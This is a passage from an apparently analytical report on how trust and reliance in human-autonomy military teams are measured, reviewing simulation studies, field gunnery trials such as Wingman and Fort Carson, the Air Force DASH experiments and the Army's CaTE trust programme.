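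Choosing how often the system should fail is hard. If an aid makes one error per 200 calls in service, only about 39 percent of 100-call sessions would contain an error, and most of those would contain just one. Researchers therefore tend to raise the error rate, perhaps to one call in ten. Participants soon learn that the aid is poor and check it more, so the experiment shows how people treat a poor aid. Only the first failure is likely to catch a participant unprepared. Researchers can insert a single failure after a long run of correct calls, but this produces only one observation per person.

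### Measuring what operators do

The basic record is a log with one line per event. Each line gives the time and content of the system's output, the ground truth, and what the operator did and when.

From this log, researchers can calculate the share of right calls that an operator accepts, H, and the share of wrong calls, F. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, turns these into two further numbers:

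d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The first number, d′, measures how well the operator tells right calls from wrong ones. The second, c, measures their general leaning, and is negative for someone inclined to accept.

Operator A in the invented example accepted 79 of 80 right calls and 16 of 20 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.40 and a c of −1.54. Operator B accepted 72 of the right calls and 4 of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. B was better at spotting errors, as the higher d′ shows, and more cautious, as the higher c shows. The distinction matters for training because a lecture on the dangers of automation might only make A more suspicious of everything, which would change c, whereas practice with the aid's typical mistakes could raise d′.

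The acceptance rate can mislead if the software counts a lack of response as acceptance, since an operator who was busy elsewhere will appear to have agreed. An operator may also override the system to follow an order or practise a skill, not because they disagree with it. Asking operators about a few of their decisions straight after the mission helps to separate these cases.

The share of time spent in autonomous mode is the minutes in that mode divided by the minutes in which the operator was free to choose it. Many systems log only the minutes in autonomous mode. If a robot's remote control is broken, its operator will spend all their time in autonomous mode, whatever they think of it.

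An operator's delay in intervening is the time from the start of a fault to the operator's first corrective action. Researchers should divide it into the time until the fault becomes visible, the time from then until the operator looks, and the time from looking to acting. A slow display causes the first delay, poor monitoring causes the second, and hesitation or misplaced confidence causes the third.

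Operators who never intervene have no delay to measure, and leaving them out makes the group look better than it is. If six operators in ten intervene after an average of five seconds and the other four let the vehicle leave the road, "five seconds" is a very misleading summary. A fair report gives the share who intervened as well as their delay. It also includes the number of interventions when nothing was wrong, because operators could catch every fault quickly by intervening constantly.

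Researchers also count how often operators check the system, and they usually treat fewer checks as a sign of trust. But an operator may check less often because another task leaves no time, or more often because the robot's camera view is interesting.

### Gaze and physiological measures

An eye tracker can show whether an operator who accepted a wrong answer had looked at the evidence against it, which helps researchers choose a remedy. An operator who never looked may need a better alert or fewer tasks, while one who did look may have misunderstood the evidence.

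Two 2026 studies, *Eyes on the Mission* and *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, used a simulated command post to study attention. Each participant acted as a mission commander protecting a political convoy in hostile territory. Three computer-simulated operators flew semi-autonomous drones to look for missiles, and the commander could call on an air-strike team and radar aircraft. The information was spread over three 70-inch touchscreens and a 55-inch tabletop display, so the commander had to keep choosing where to look. Simulated teammates behave consistently for every participant, which makes results easier to compare across participants, but using them means the studies can't show how human teammates influence each other's trust.

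*Attention Dynamics* applies recurrence analysis to gaze, measuring how often the eyes return to the same places and whether they do so in the same order. A highly repetitive pattern could come from a disciplined scan of the displays or from a commander who keeps looking at two screens while a missile appears on the third. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know where the missile was and whether the commander found it.

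Physiological measures are attractive because they can be recorded continuously without interrupting the task. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that considers heart-rate variability and brain activity as measures of trust. However, these signals change with effort, arousal and many other factors.

| Signal | Usual interpretation | What else can cause it |
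|---|---|---|
| Long or frequent looks at the system | The operator is checking it | A confusing display, or staring without taking anything in |
| Wider pupils | More mental effort | Dimmer light |
| Less variation between heartbeats | Mental strain | Physical exertion, changes in breathing |
| More sweat on the skin | Stress or alertness | Heat, movement |
| Change in the brain's electrical activity | Effort or loss of attention | Blinking, tense muscles, vibration |

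None of these signals shows whether an operator is worried about the machine or the enemy. Researchers learn more from a measurement when they compare the same person in two matched moments, one with a fault and one without.

### The 13-soldier simulation

Military Times describes an Army Research Laboratory study, dated 30 September 2026, in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed air and ground formation in a two-week simulation. They had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft from the Army's programme for new helicopters. They also shared a set of "launched effects", small drones that a moving aircraft or vehicle releases. People controlled the opposing force. The researchers found that the soldiers adapted quickly, developed effective ways of coordinating, and kept a stable self-rated workload as the missions became more complex.

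The stable workload ratings are encouraging evidence that 13 trained people can run a formation of this kind for two weeks without feeling overwhelmed. But several things could have kept the ratings stable. The software may have done the extra work, or the soldiers may have improved with practice as the missions got harder. They may also have stopped checking what the machines did, which would keep workload down until a machine made a serious mistake. Deliberately introducing machine failures near the end of the second week could have shown whether the soldiers were still checking. Military Times gives no figures for how often the soldiers accepted or corrected the machines' actions.

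The human opponents made the simulation more realistic, since people change tactics when they lose, but they also prevented the researchers from repeating a mission exactly. A harder mission may have been harder because of the scenario or because the opponents played better. The 13 soldiers also worked together, so their ratings are detailed evidence about one formation rather than 13 separate tests. Military Times cautions that the study did not demonstrate autonomous manoeuvre by a brigade.

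In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore (2025) compared missions with and without software assistance. Twenty-eight military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, alternating between the two conditions. The software prompted them to switch tasks and allowed the work to be allocated flexibly. Because the same people worked in both conditions, differences in ability between participants could not explain a difference in results between the conditions.

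Missions with the software had higher cognitive efficiency, meaning a better balance between performance and workload. A common formula for this balance is

E = (zP − zW) / √2,

where zP and zW are performance and workload in standard deviations from the average. If performance stays at the average and workload falls by one standard deviation, E rises from 0 to about 0.71. A higher score can therefore mean that people achieve the same result with less effort, which may be exactly what a tired crew needs. It can also mean that they have stopped checking a system that happened to be right. Anyone using E should report performance and workload separately as well, along with performance on the occasions when the system was wrong.

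### Marines who trained their own robot

Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues (2020), in *This is my robot*, asked whether Marines would trust a ground robot more if they had helped to train it. Their experiment, which moved from a game to a real robot, illustrates several of the behavioural measures.

Forty infantry Marines, from lance corporals to sergeants, took part in an experiment with a robot at an urban combat range at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. In one group, 19 Marines played a game in which they believed they were training the robot by repeating basic tasks. The other 21 played a similar game to learn what an off-the-shelf robot could do. Each Marine then chose whether the real robot should scout a courtyard and clear a building autonomously or under remote control.

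A hidden researcher drove the supposedly autonomous robot, using a technique called "Wizard of Oz". The driver imitated the style of play of the Marines who thought they had trained the robot, and followed a fixed script for the others. Researchers told Marines who chose remote control that it was faulty, so everyone ended up using the "autonomous" mode. While the robot worked, the Marines counted blocks on a screen, a task that stood in for the coordination a squad leader has to do. They could check the robot's camera view on another screen, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Afterwards they filled in a version of the Jian trust scale.

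| | Trained the robot | Off-the-shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| Average glances at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Average trust score (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.96 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Bad weather ended the experiment early, leaving fewer participants than planned. The results are compatible with trust being about a third of a point higher for the trained robot or two-thirds of a point higher for the other one, so the study doesn't show that training the robot makes no difference.

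The first group spent about 28 percent longer in the game, a significant difference. Yurkovich and colleagues suggest that the extra time, together with the larger share choosing autonomous mode, may indicate that Marines prefer a robot they have trained. Time alone is weak evidence for this, because training a robot may take longer than learning to drive one.

The glances are also hard to interpret. In the first group the standard deviation was 36.8, almost as large as the average, so some Marines looked at the screen far more often than others. Yurkovich and colleagues took fewer glances as a sign of more trust, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan's model, in which people check a machine to update their expectations of it. But a Marine absorbed in counting blocks would also have glanced at the screen less.

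The experiment did not include seeded failures. The robot worked properly both for Marines who checked it constantly and for those who never did, so the experiment could not show whose approach would have caught a mistake. Yurkovich and colleagues sensibly propose that a repeat increase participants' vulnerability, with rewards and penalties, and let them watch what their robot has learned before using it. Adding a few errors would also make it a test of calibration.

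The robotic mule simulations that Konaev and colleagues describe did include errors, and trust fell even when the robot displayed more of its reasoning.

That result may be good news, because operators should trust a robot less when it errs, and a display that kept trust high would encourage overreliance. It is more useful to test whether the display helps operators identify the robot's bad decisions. An operator who sees that the robot has mistaken a shadow for a ditch can correct that route and still accept the next one. This operator may have a much higher d′ than one without the display, even if their average trust is no higher.

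### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas on battle management, the work of deciding which aircraft and other forces should respond to each threat. The series is called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies bring or write tools that propose courses of action, and the Air Force compares the proposals with those of people working without the tools.

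In the second experiment, in 2025, the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the two-week event, said the machines were sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop, which observed part of the event. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions.

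The third experiment also measured quality. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48 percent of them viable and tactically valid. Machines produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's recommendations were viable. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* similarly reports that the work takes minutes or tens of minutes by hand and tens of seconds by machine.

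These differences are large, and the gap in speed is unlikely to be due to chance. The 97 percent figure needs more careful interpretation because it is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent covers all the human options. The best human team may have done considerably better than 48 percent.

The figures also cover only what the machines produced, not what operators did with it. A commander can carry out only one plan at a time, and a tool that generates 1,000 options at 97 percent viability will include 30 that aren't viable. A study of reliance would need to measure how often operators choose one of those 30, and whether the other 970 help them or just take time to read.

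Checking such a good tool may be harder than it sounds. Suppose an operator sees 100 recommendations, 97 of them viable, and replaces each one they reject with their own plan, which is viable 48 percent of the time. If they reject all three bad recommendations and three good ones by mistake, they keep 94 viable plans and add about 2.9 of their own. That makes 96.9, slightly fewer than the 97 they would have had by accepting everything. Real options differ in more than viability, and an operator may reject a workable plan because it endangers civilians. Still, if the published rates are roughly right, a human check will improve viability only if operators are very selective about what they reject.

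The tools can also change during the experiment. According to a DefenseScoop photograph caption, operators at the May 2026 event, which included the Space Force, gave developers immediate feedback to speed up the software cycle. This is a good way to improve a tool. But if a team does better on the last day than on the first, researchers can't separate the effects of practice from those of new code unless they record which version each team used and keep one version unchanged for comparison.

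Air Force researchers also analysed operators' workload during the July 2026 experiment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Their data would be more useful alongside a comparison of how the operators alone, the tool alone and the two together perform on the same problems.

### Experiments in real aircraft

A test aircraft provides some of the physical experience that a simulator lacks, and a safety pilot keeps the risk tolerable. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for dogfights, used an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa with sensors that recorded pilots' physiological responses. In the flights DARPA described in 2021, a safety pilot made the control movements the software called for, so that the software seemed to the pilot under study to be flying the aircraft. DARPA's announcement described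 the method but reported no findings about trust.

This Wizard of Oz arrangement with a jet let researchers measure reactions before the software was ready to fly. Hard turns raise a pilot's heart rate whoever is flying, so researchers would need to compare the same manoeuvre under apparent machine control and under known human control. Even then, a difference could reflect surprise rather than distrust.

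*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines test pilots' and engineers' trust in a small two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Ribbit, a Toronto company, had equipped the aeroplane to taxi, take off, cruise and land autonomously, and several Ribbit employees wrote the study with staff from Canada's defence research agency and air force. They reviewed about 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers looked at cockpit video, displays and graphs from their own flights and estimated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

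They also estimated how much trust they needed to let the software continue. In Wang and colleagues' model, a person takes over when this threshold rises above their trust. The threshold rose with speed and vibration during take-off, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, and was highest on landing. In cruise, trust grew slowly because the software held its course more precisely than the pilot did.

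Behavioural measures can easily mislead. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing out of impatience rather than fear, because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste. In tests that shook the aircraft to measure its stability, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. A questionnaire about the software's competence would probably have missed their reluctance to let it make the same movements.

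The ratings are weak evidence because the crew made them long after the flights. The crew relied on clues such as body language and how often the pilot had disengaged the autopilot, so the disengagements can't independently confirm the ratings. The video is better evidence because observers who don't know how a flight ended could time how long the pilot's hand stayed near the switch.

More importantly, Wang and colleagues analysed normal flights, which cannot show whether a pilot's trust is well calibrated. Imagine two pilots whose trust rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over a year. One has learned that the software handles crosswinds well and is ready to take over when a sensor ices up. The other has relaxed because nothing has gone wrong. Their trust curves are identical, and they would behave differently only on a flight where the software is wrong or close to its limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge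 that the flights were not designed for research on trust, and they call for follow-up studies with specific, repeatable manoeuvres. These could include failures introduced on purpose at a safe height.

### How far the results carry to the field

A review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that most took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world. Baker, an Army researcher, told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence, that most studies of how such teams communicate involve two to four people and usually no more than one autonomous system. A platoon may have 20 or 30 soldiers with several vehicles and autonomous systems. In a group that size, a soldier may rely on a robot because the sergeant does, which a study of one operator can't detect.

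Participants are often cadets or civilians. For example, the Army Research Laboratory worked with West Point cadets on a simulated gunnery team of crewed and uncrewed vehicles to assess possible measures of trust and cohesion, according to the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*. Cadets are suitable for testing whether a measure works, but less so for estimating how often an experienced crew would accept a false target, because experience can make people either better at spotting errors or more complacent.

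The absence of danger probably matters most, and it is hard to say which way it biases the results. Fear might make an operator check more carefully, or it might take up so much attention that they accept whatever the screen shows. The Canadian pilots' reluctance to let the software shake the aircraft suggests that physical sensation alone can change how much people rely on automation. The crew had rehearsed every test in simulation, but a simulator that stays still could not have reproduced that sensation. Prizes and penalties can give participants something to lose, but they are a poor substitute for the risk that a friend will die.

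Communications in these experiments are also often more reliable than they would be in combat. Researchers can program delays and dropouts, but a scripted 30-second gap is easier to work around than jamming that begins just as the operator needs information. When the link fails, operators must decide whether to rely on a machine they can no longer see, and researchers can't observe that decision in a study where the link never fails.

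One way to measure the gap between simulated and real settings is to run the same task in both. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) assigned participants to a security task with robots in either a virtual world or a real one, and compared their trust, situation awareness, workload and strategy. Earlier research on people working with a single robot had often found that they perceived it differently in the two settings. Such comparisons are especially useful if they include the same errors in both settings. Operators might catch 80 percent of the errors in the simulator and 60 percent with the real robot, but do better with the same display in both. The simulator would then be reliable for deciding which display to buy, even though it would underestimate how many errors operators miss with the real robot.

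## Trials with troops on ranges and in exercises

A soldier experiment is a field trial in which a unit tests prototype equipment. The soldiers know the job the machine is meant to help with, and they do it outdoors with real vehicles. But much of what happens is outside the researchers' control, including whether the machine works that day.

### A soldier experiment from start to finish

Wingman was a US Army programme to develop an armed robotic truck that a crew controls from a second truck. In October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines became the first troops to operate the robot, during a week on a gunnery range at Fort Benning, Georgia (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019, *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*).

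Organisers rarely choose a unit at random. The four Marines taught combat skills and had all deployed on combat operations. The four soldiers were cavalry scouts from a brigade that trains other scouts, and all had already qualified on a similar gunnery test. Experts like these are good at telling developers what is wrong with a machine, but an ordinary crew would probably have scored lower.

An engineer drove the control truck. The troops in the other four seats were a commander, an operator who moved the robot, a gunner who aimed and fired its weapon, and a scout who found targets with a long-range sensor.

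Training began with classroom lessons and a simulator, then continued on the range. The simulator included a feature that automatically swings the weapon towards a target that a crew member has marked. Both crews liked it and asked for it on the real robot, where engineers had not activated it because of accuracy problems. The crews had therefore trained with an aid they did not have on the range. Updates to parts of the simulator as late as the Friday before also caused faults during Monday's training. Any measurement of trust taken straight after the simulator sessions would therefore have applied to the simulated system rather than the real robot.

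The crews ran the missions first without ammunition, then with blanks, and finally with live rounds. A safety restriction ruled out live fire on the move, so the robot stayed in place whenever its weapon was loaded. Each run consisted of the same seven engagements. In each one, evaluators exposed targets for 50 seconds and scored the crew out of 100 for speed, performance and communication.

On the last day, the soldiers scored 677 out of 700 in a dry run and 563 with live rounds. The Marines scored 579 and 327. The scoring may explain part of the gap between dry and live scores, because nothing hits the target in a dry run and the timing depended entirely on the commander's judgement. In live fire, whether the target falls provides ground truth. The live runs also had misfires and one shot so high that it forced a ceasefire.

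The soldiers had scored only 519 in Monday's dry run. They clearly improved, but they may have been learning the course as well as how to use the robot. Two participants asked for more varied training, and Schaefer and colleagues, summarizing the feedback, warn that rehearsing a single scenario can make crews overconfident.

The researchers used recordings of the runs to compile a log of about 30 problems. The log lists the date, run and engagement for each problem and classifies it as technical, usability, team coordination or training. A reader can use the log to distinguish a crew that was slow to fire from one whose gunner had lost control of the weapon.

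The troops also gave individual written feedback and held a daily after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened and why. Gunners complained that the weapon and its camera jumped when they armed it. The crews had been disarming the weapon after every target, a standard safety procedure that the developers hadn't considered. When a gunner then gripped the handle to move the disarmed weapon, it entered a surveillance mode that raised the barrel, as it was designed to do. A log would have recorded the jumps, but to fix the problem, engineers also needed to know what the gunners were doing and why.

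After-action reviews are less reliable for measuring opinion because participants hear each other's answers, a junior operator may hesitate to contradict the commander, and the crew may already know its score. Researchers can get more independent answers by having each soldier write theirs down before the review.

Crew members reported that losing the link to the robot damaged their trust in it, and that the weapon's unreliability made them feel unsafe. They had good reason to feel unsafe, because on the last day the weapon kept firing after a Marine gunner released the safety switch. The gunners aimed and fired entirely by remote control, so these comments are not evidence about trust in an autonomous weapon.

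### Fort Carson, 2020

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, from early July to early August 2020. According to Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, the Army used two control vehicles based on the Bradley, an armoured fighting vehicle, and four robotic stand-ins built on the chassis of the older M113 troop carrier.

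Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part. Four operated the control vehicles, and eight were operators or gunners for the robotic vehicles. They practised in simulation before training on the actual vehicles. Four robotic vehicle crews then took a live-fire gunnery test, in which a crew needed at least 70 out of 100 points to qualify in an engagement.

| Engagement | Crew 3 | Crew 4 | Crew 6 | Crew 7 |
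|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Second | 89 | 100 | 85 | 5 |
| Third | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fifth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sixth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seventh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **689** | **600** | **685** | **299** |

By these scores, the crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures. Its members were slow to identify targets and then slow to hit them. The paper gives Crew 3's total as 684, but the crew's seven scores sum to 689, which also fits the printed average for the four crews. The text mentions ten engagements but the table shows only seven, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

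The robotic vehicle crews also rated their agreement with statements about the vehicle from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. All the averages were below 4.

| Statement about the robotic vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The paper doesn't give the number of ratings behind each average. Eight soldiers in four crews would presumably include four operators, but four whole-number ratings cannot average 1.57. The operators' averages all fit seven questionnaires and the gunners' fit six, so some soldiers may have answered more than once or changed seats. If there were seven operator questionnaires, only six ratings of 1 and one of 4 would produce the published average and standard deviation for "autonomous".

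In a separate questionnaire, soldiers rated their trust in the equipment that shows crews their surroundings, such as 360-degree cameras, on a scale from 0 to 100. Operators' trust averaged 25.9, while the other roles averaged between about 43 and 52. The standard deviations were all above 30, so soldiers in the same role disagreed widely. Brewer and colleagues attribute some of this to faults in the displays.

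The soldiers could have low trust and still score well at gunnery because they chose to do many tasks by hand. They had reason to, since the robotic vehicles could travel only slowly in autonomous mode, partly for safety, and technical faults were common enough to come up in the after-action reviews. Roque reports that the target-recognition software worked when a vehicle was stationary but still needed improvement for use on the move. The weapon's stabilisation also needed improvement.

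As a result, researchers can learn little about the autonomy from the scores, which mainly show that most of these crews could hit targets with a remotely controlled gun after a few weeks. To learn more, they would need to record which functions were automatic in each engagement and compare crews' scores when they fought by hand with their scores when they used the software.

It is also unclear whether the soldiers trusted the vehicles too little. Brewer and colleagues describe some soldiers' trust as "less than optimal", but a prototype with frequent faults deserves low trust, and an operator who rates it 1 or 2 for trustworthiness may be right. The paper doesn't report how often each vehicle did what its crew asked, which one would need to know to judge whether trust was too low.

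The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomy 2.00 on average, although they had not used the self-driving functions. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators influenced them. That seems plausible, and such influence is one reason ratings from members of the same crew are not independent. But gunners can also notice for themselves that the vehicle keeps stopping, even when they aren't driving. Asking each gunner what they had seen and what the operator had told them would help to separate these influences.

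Opinions from the control vehicles are even harder to interpret. On a 13-item questionnaire about the gunnery exercise, scored from 1 to 5, control vehicle operators averaged 2.15 and gunners 2.66, compared with 2.97 and 3.34 for the robotic vehicle crews. The soldiers in the control vehicle roles played little part in moving or firing the robots during gunnery, and their lower scores may reflect that.

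The Army concluded from its testing at Fort Carson that robotic vehicles could extend a unit's reach once three technologies matured: a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement (Aliotta, 2022, *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*). It also concluded that a two-person crew could shoot, move and communicate, but would need technology to lighten its mental load on long missions.

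A second experiment took place at Fort Hood, Texas, in the summer of 2022, with six control vehicles and 12 robotic ones across four platoons. For about five weeks, soldiers trained on the vehicles and used them for reconnaissance and security tasks against troops from another regiment. Officials planned to collect quantitative and qualitative data, but the Army doesn't appear to have published trust scores or performance figures, so it isn't clear whether trust had improved since Fort Carson.

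The nearest thing to a finding about trust is a comment by Mandel Machart, a network specialist on the development team, that soldiers were starting to feel comfortable using the robots for reconnaissance in risky areas. Machart was there and heard the soldiers talk, but his account is second-hand and he had an interest in the vehicles' success.

Major Cory Wallace, who led work on the requirements for the robots, warned that a vehicle that isn't useful and reliable "will rarely leave the motor pool". Researchers could test this by logging how often units take their robots out.

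### Analysing what crew members say

Crews talk constantly during gunnery, so recording their speech provides data without interrupting them. AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems* reports that Anthony Baker of the Army Research Laboratory transcribed the speech of one soldier crew and one Marine crew on a gunnery range at Fort Benning. These appear to be the Wingman crews. Baker noted who spoke to whom, how often and when.

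Exchanges between the commander and the gunner made up almost half of all talk in the soldier crew and about 35 percent in the Marine crew, where the rest of the talk was spread more evenly. The Marines performed worse. Baker thinks they shared more information with one another because they were still working out an unfamiliar task, whereas the soldiers had more experience of gunnery.

If he is right, the pattern of speech indicates how well a crew knows its job. That pattern would be useful to an instructor, but it isn't yet a measure of trust in the robot. The two crews also differed in service, training and the faults they encountered, and any of these differences could have affected both how they talked and how they scored.

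At Fort Carson, Brewer and colleagues ran transcripts of four gunnery runs through a program that calculates what share of the words belong to categories such as emotion or perception. Perception words, such as "look" and "heard", typically made up 6 to 8 percent of the crews' words, compared with about 2.7 percent in ordinary writing and conversation. In the lowest-scoring run, perception words made up about 4 percent.

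Brewer and colleagues see this as a possible indicator of how well a team is working, and perhaps of trust. The evidence is very thin, because there were only four runs. Even if the two measures were unrelated, the run with the lowest score would have a one in four chance of also having the fewest perception words. Causation might also go the other way, because a crew that can't find its targets has less to describe.

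Researchers studying trust may do better to look for particular remarks, such as an operator announcing that they are taking manual control or asking a colleague to confirm what the software has marked. If the researchers know when the software marked the target, they can measure how long the crew hesitated and judge whether the hesitation was justified.

Baker and colleagues reviewed 11 ways of analysing communication between people and autonomous systems. Some need only a record of who spoke to whom and when. Others need the exact words, and someone usually has to transcribe these from a recording because speech recognition works badly in a noisy vehicle where soldiers use jargon and talk over one another. Results that depend on transcripts therefore tend to arrive too late for the after-action review, where the crew could have explained what they meant.

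For later experiments, Brewer and colleagues planned to use review software designed for crews that work with robotic vehicles. Showing everyone the same record of what the robot did should make the discussion more accurate, but it could also change what soldiers remember. Researchers who want to know what an operator believed at the time should therefore ask before showing the record.

### The Armaments Center's trust programme

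The most ambitious public programme of this kind started in 2023, when the Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy. The Army's Armaments Center took on the work on autonomous weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Armaments Center collected data from 114 soldiers in six kinds of event.

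| Event | Soldiers | What the soldiers did | When they answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with and without imagined robots | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone and watched live drops | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After the simulation |
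| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought with simulated munitions for three weeks; 11 used an armed drone | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 used a drone that drops munitions, 6 an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, and after using the weapon |

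Asking the same soldiers several times is much more informative than asking once. In an invented example, their average trust in a drone is 4.0 before training, 5.5 after it and 4.2 after the missions. The final score alone would suggest that the soldiers had no strong view. All three scores together would suggest that the training gave them high expectations and that the missions disappointed them. An instructor could respond, for instance, by showing trainees the drone's typical failures.

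In the live-fire event, the researchers also assigned the 18 drone users to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, which is rare in field trials. If they recorded the success rate in each group, they could test whether trust depends on reliability, much as Porter and Fealing did with their online game, but with soldiers and a physical weapon.

The drones were less durable than the plan required, and the event ended when all three had broken. Mezzacappa and colleagues call these failures an important data point on soldiers' trust, and they are right that soldiers should take them into account. But the failures also make the groups harder to compare, because soldiers whose drone had worked well may have changed their minds after hearing that every drone had failed.

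The four-legged robot malfunctioned too. The researchers had intended soldiers to fire it at static targets with live ammunition, but only four of the six managed to align its sights and complete a round of practice. An average based only on those four would probably overstate trust, because the robot had worked for them. A fair analysis would include the other two soldiers and describe what went wrong.

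Besides using questionnaires, the researchers lived alongside soldiers and decision-makers for a month, from before the soldiers trained on the equipment until after the force-on-force exercises. They attached audio recorders to the uniforms or packs of commanders and operators, clipped body cameras to operators, set up more cameras on tripods and followed the platoons on foot. The recordings cover planning, missions, damage assessment and the discussion afterwards.

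This method can capture things that soldiers would not think to mention. For example, a body camera might show an operator looking up at the sky to check what the screen shows, or handing the controller to a friend, but the footage can't always show why. The operator may also check more than usual because a researcher is standing nearby, although that effect should fade over a month.

Cameras can interfere with the work as well. During the Wingman trial, the Marines asked the researchers to remove cameras from the windscreen because they blocked the view. Someone also has to go through the footage. In 2025 Mezzacappa and colleagues were still processing theirs, and recordings from the table-top exercise had to be screened because the discussions took place in a classified space.

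The programme drew on its earlier events to design the simulator study. It reused the terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise, and built in mistakes that operators and machines had made there and in the force-on-force exercise. Researchers who seed failures often have to guess what a realistic one looks like, and using observed mistakes avoids this.

The team also wrote its own questionnaire because it believed general trust scales did not cover what is distinctive about weapons in battle. With advice from West Point, it asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier fights beside, in tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding fire on friendly troops. The questionnaire combined 1-to-5 ratings, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

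A factor analysis of the answers from the force-on-force, integration and virtual events produced four factors. One reflected whether the machine works and follows the mission plan, another reflected negligence or danger, and a third reflected how the machine compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive statements about trust loaded on it negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust".

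They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. To give an invented example, a soldier who trusts a drone only to find the enemy cannot properly answer "I trust the drone to find and attack the enemy". The sample may also have contributed, since the three events had 67 soldiers in total, which is few for sorting out four factors. The comparison with a battle buddy is another complication because the answer depends on how good the buddy is.

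The team deserves credit for publishing this result, because a programme under pressure to produce a trust score could have averaged the answers. However, the result makes any scores from this version difficult to interpret.

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a conference presentation (Mezzacappa, 2025), reports some findings on soldiers' preferences. Soldiers advising engineers most often asked for weapons that are simple and reliable and don't slow the unit down. They also wanted a kill switch and a display of the system's status. One soldier's guidance was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers preferred joysticks to voice commands, which they expected to fail in the chaos of battle. They mostly pictured commanders at company level or above holding autonomous weapons and lending them out as needed.

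Another questionnaire, which 22 soldiers answered, is a promising start for measuring reliance. It asked what level of confidence an AI system would have to report before the soldier would act on its output. The questions covered human, vehicle and robotic targets and different stages of an attack. If a soldier says they would require 90 percent before firing at a vehicle, researchers could check this in an exercise by recording the confidence on the screen each time the soldier fires or holds back.

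Researchers would also need to check whether the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is right only 75 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence, a soldier who keeps strictly to their threshold will still make many more mistakes than they intended. Ground truth from the exercise would reveal both problems.

The programme doesn't appear to have published soldiers' trust scores from the individual events, the comparison between the three drone groups or an analysis of the video. So far it is more useful as a guide to collecting data than as evidence of whether soldiers' trust is well calibrated.

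### Measurements and feedback in the 2026 exercises

In July 2026 the Army held a much larger event, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin, California. More than 8,500 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division tried nearly 100 technologies against the resident unit that plays the enemy at the training centre, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). The event centred on a prototype command network, Next Generation Command and Control.

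Evaluators from the Army Test and Evaluation Command collected soldiers' comments and paired them with data from the systems, such as measures of network performance. If a soldier reported that an application was not working properly, the evaluators would look for the cause in its logs. This method is sensible because evaluators can use the comments to decide where to look in the logs, which record what the software did. To study reliance, they would also need logs of what soldiers did with the software's output and whether that output was correct.

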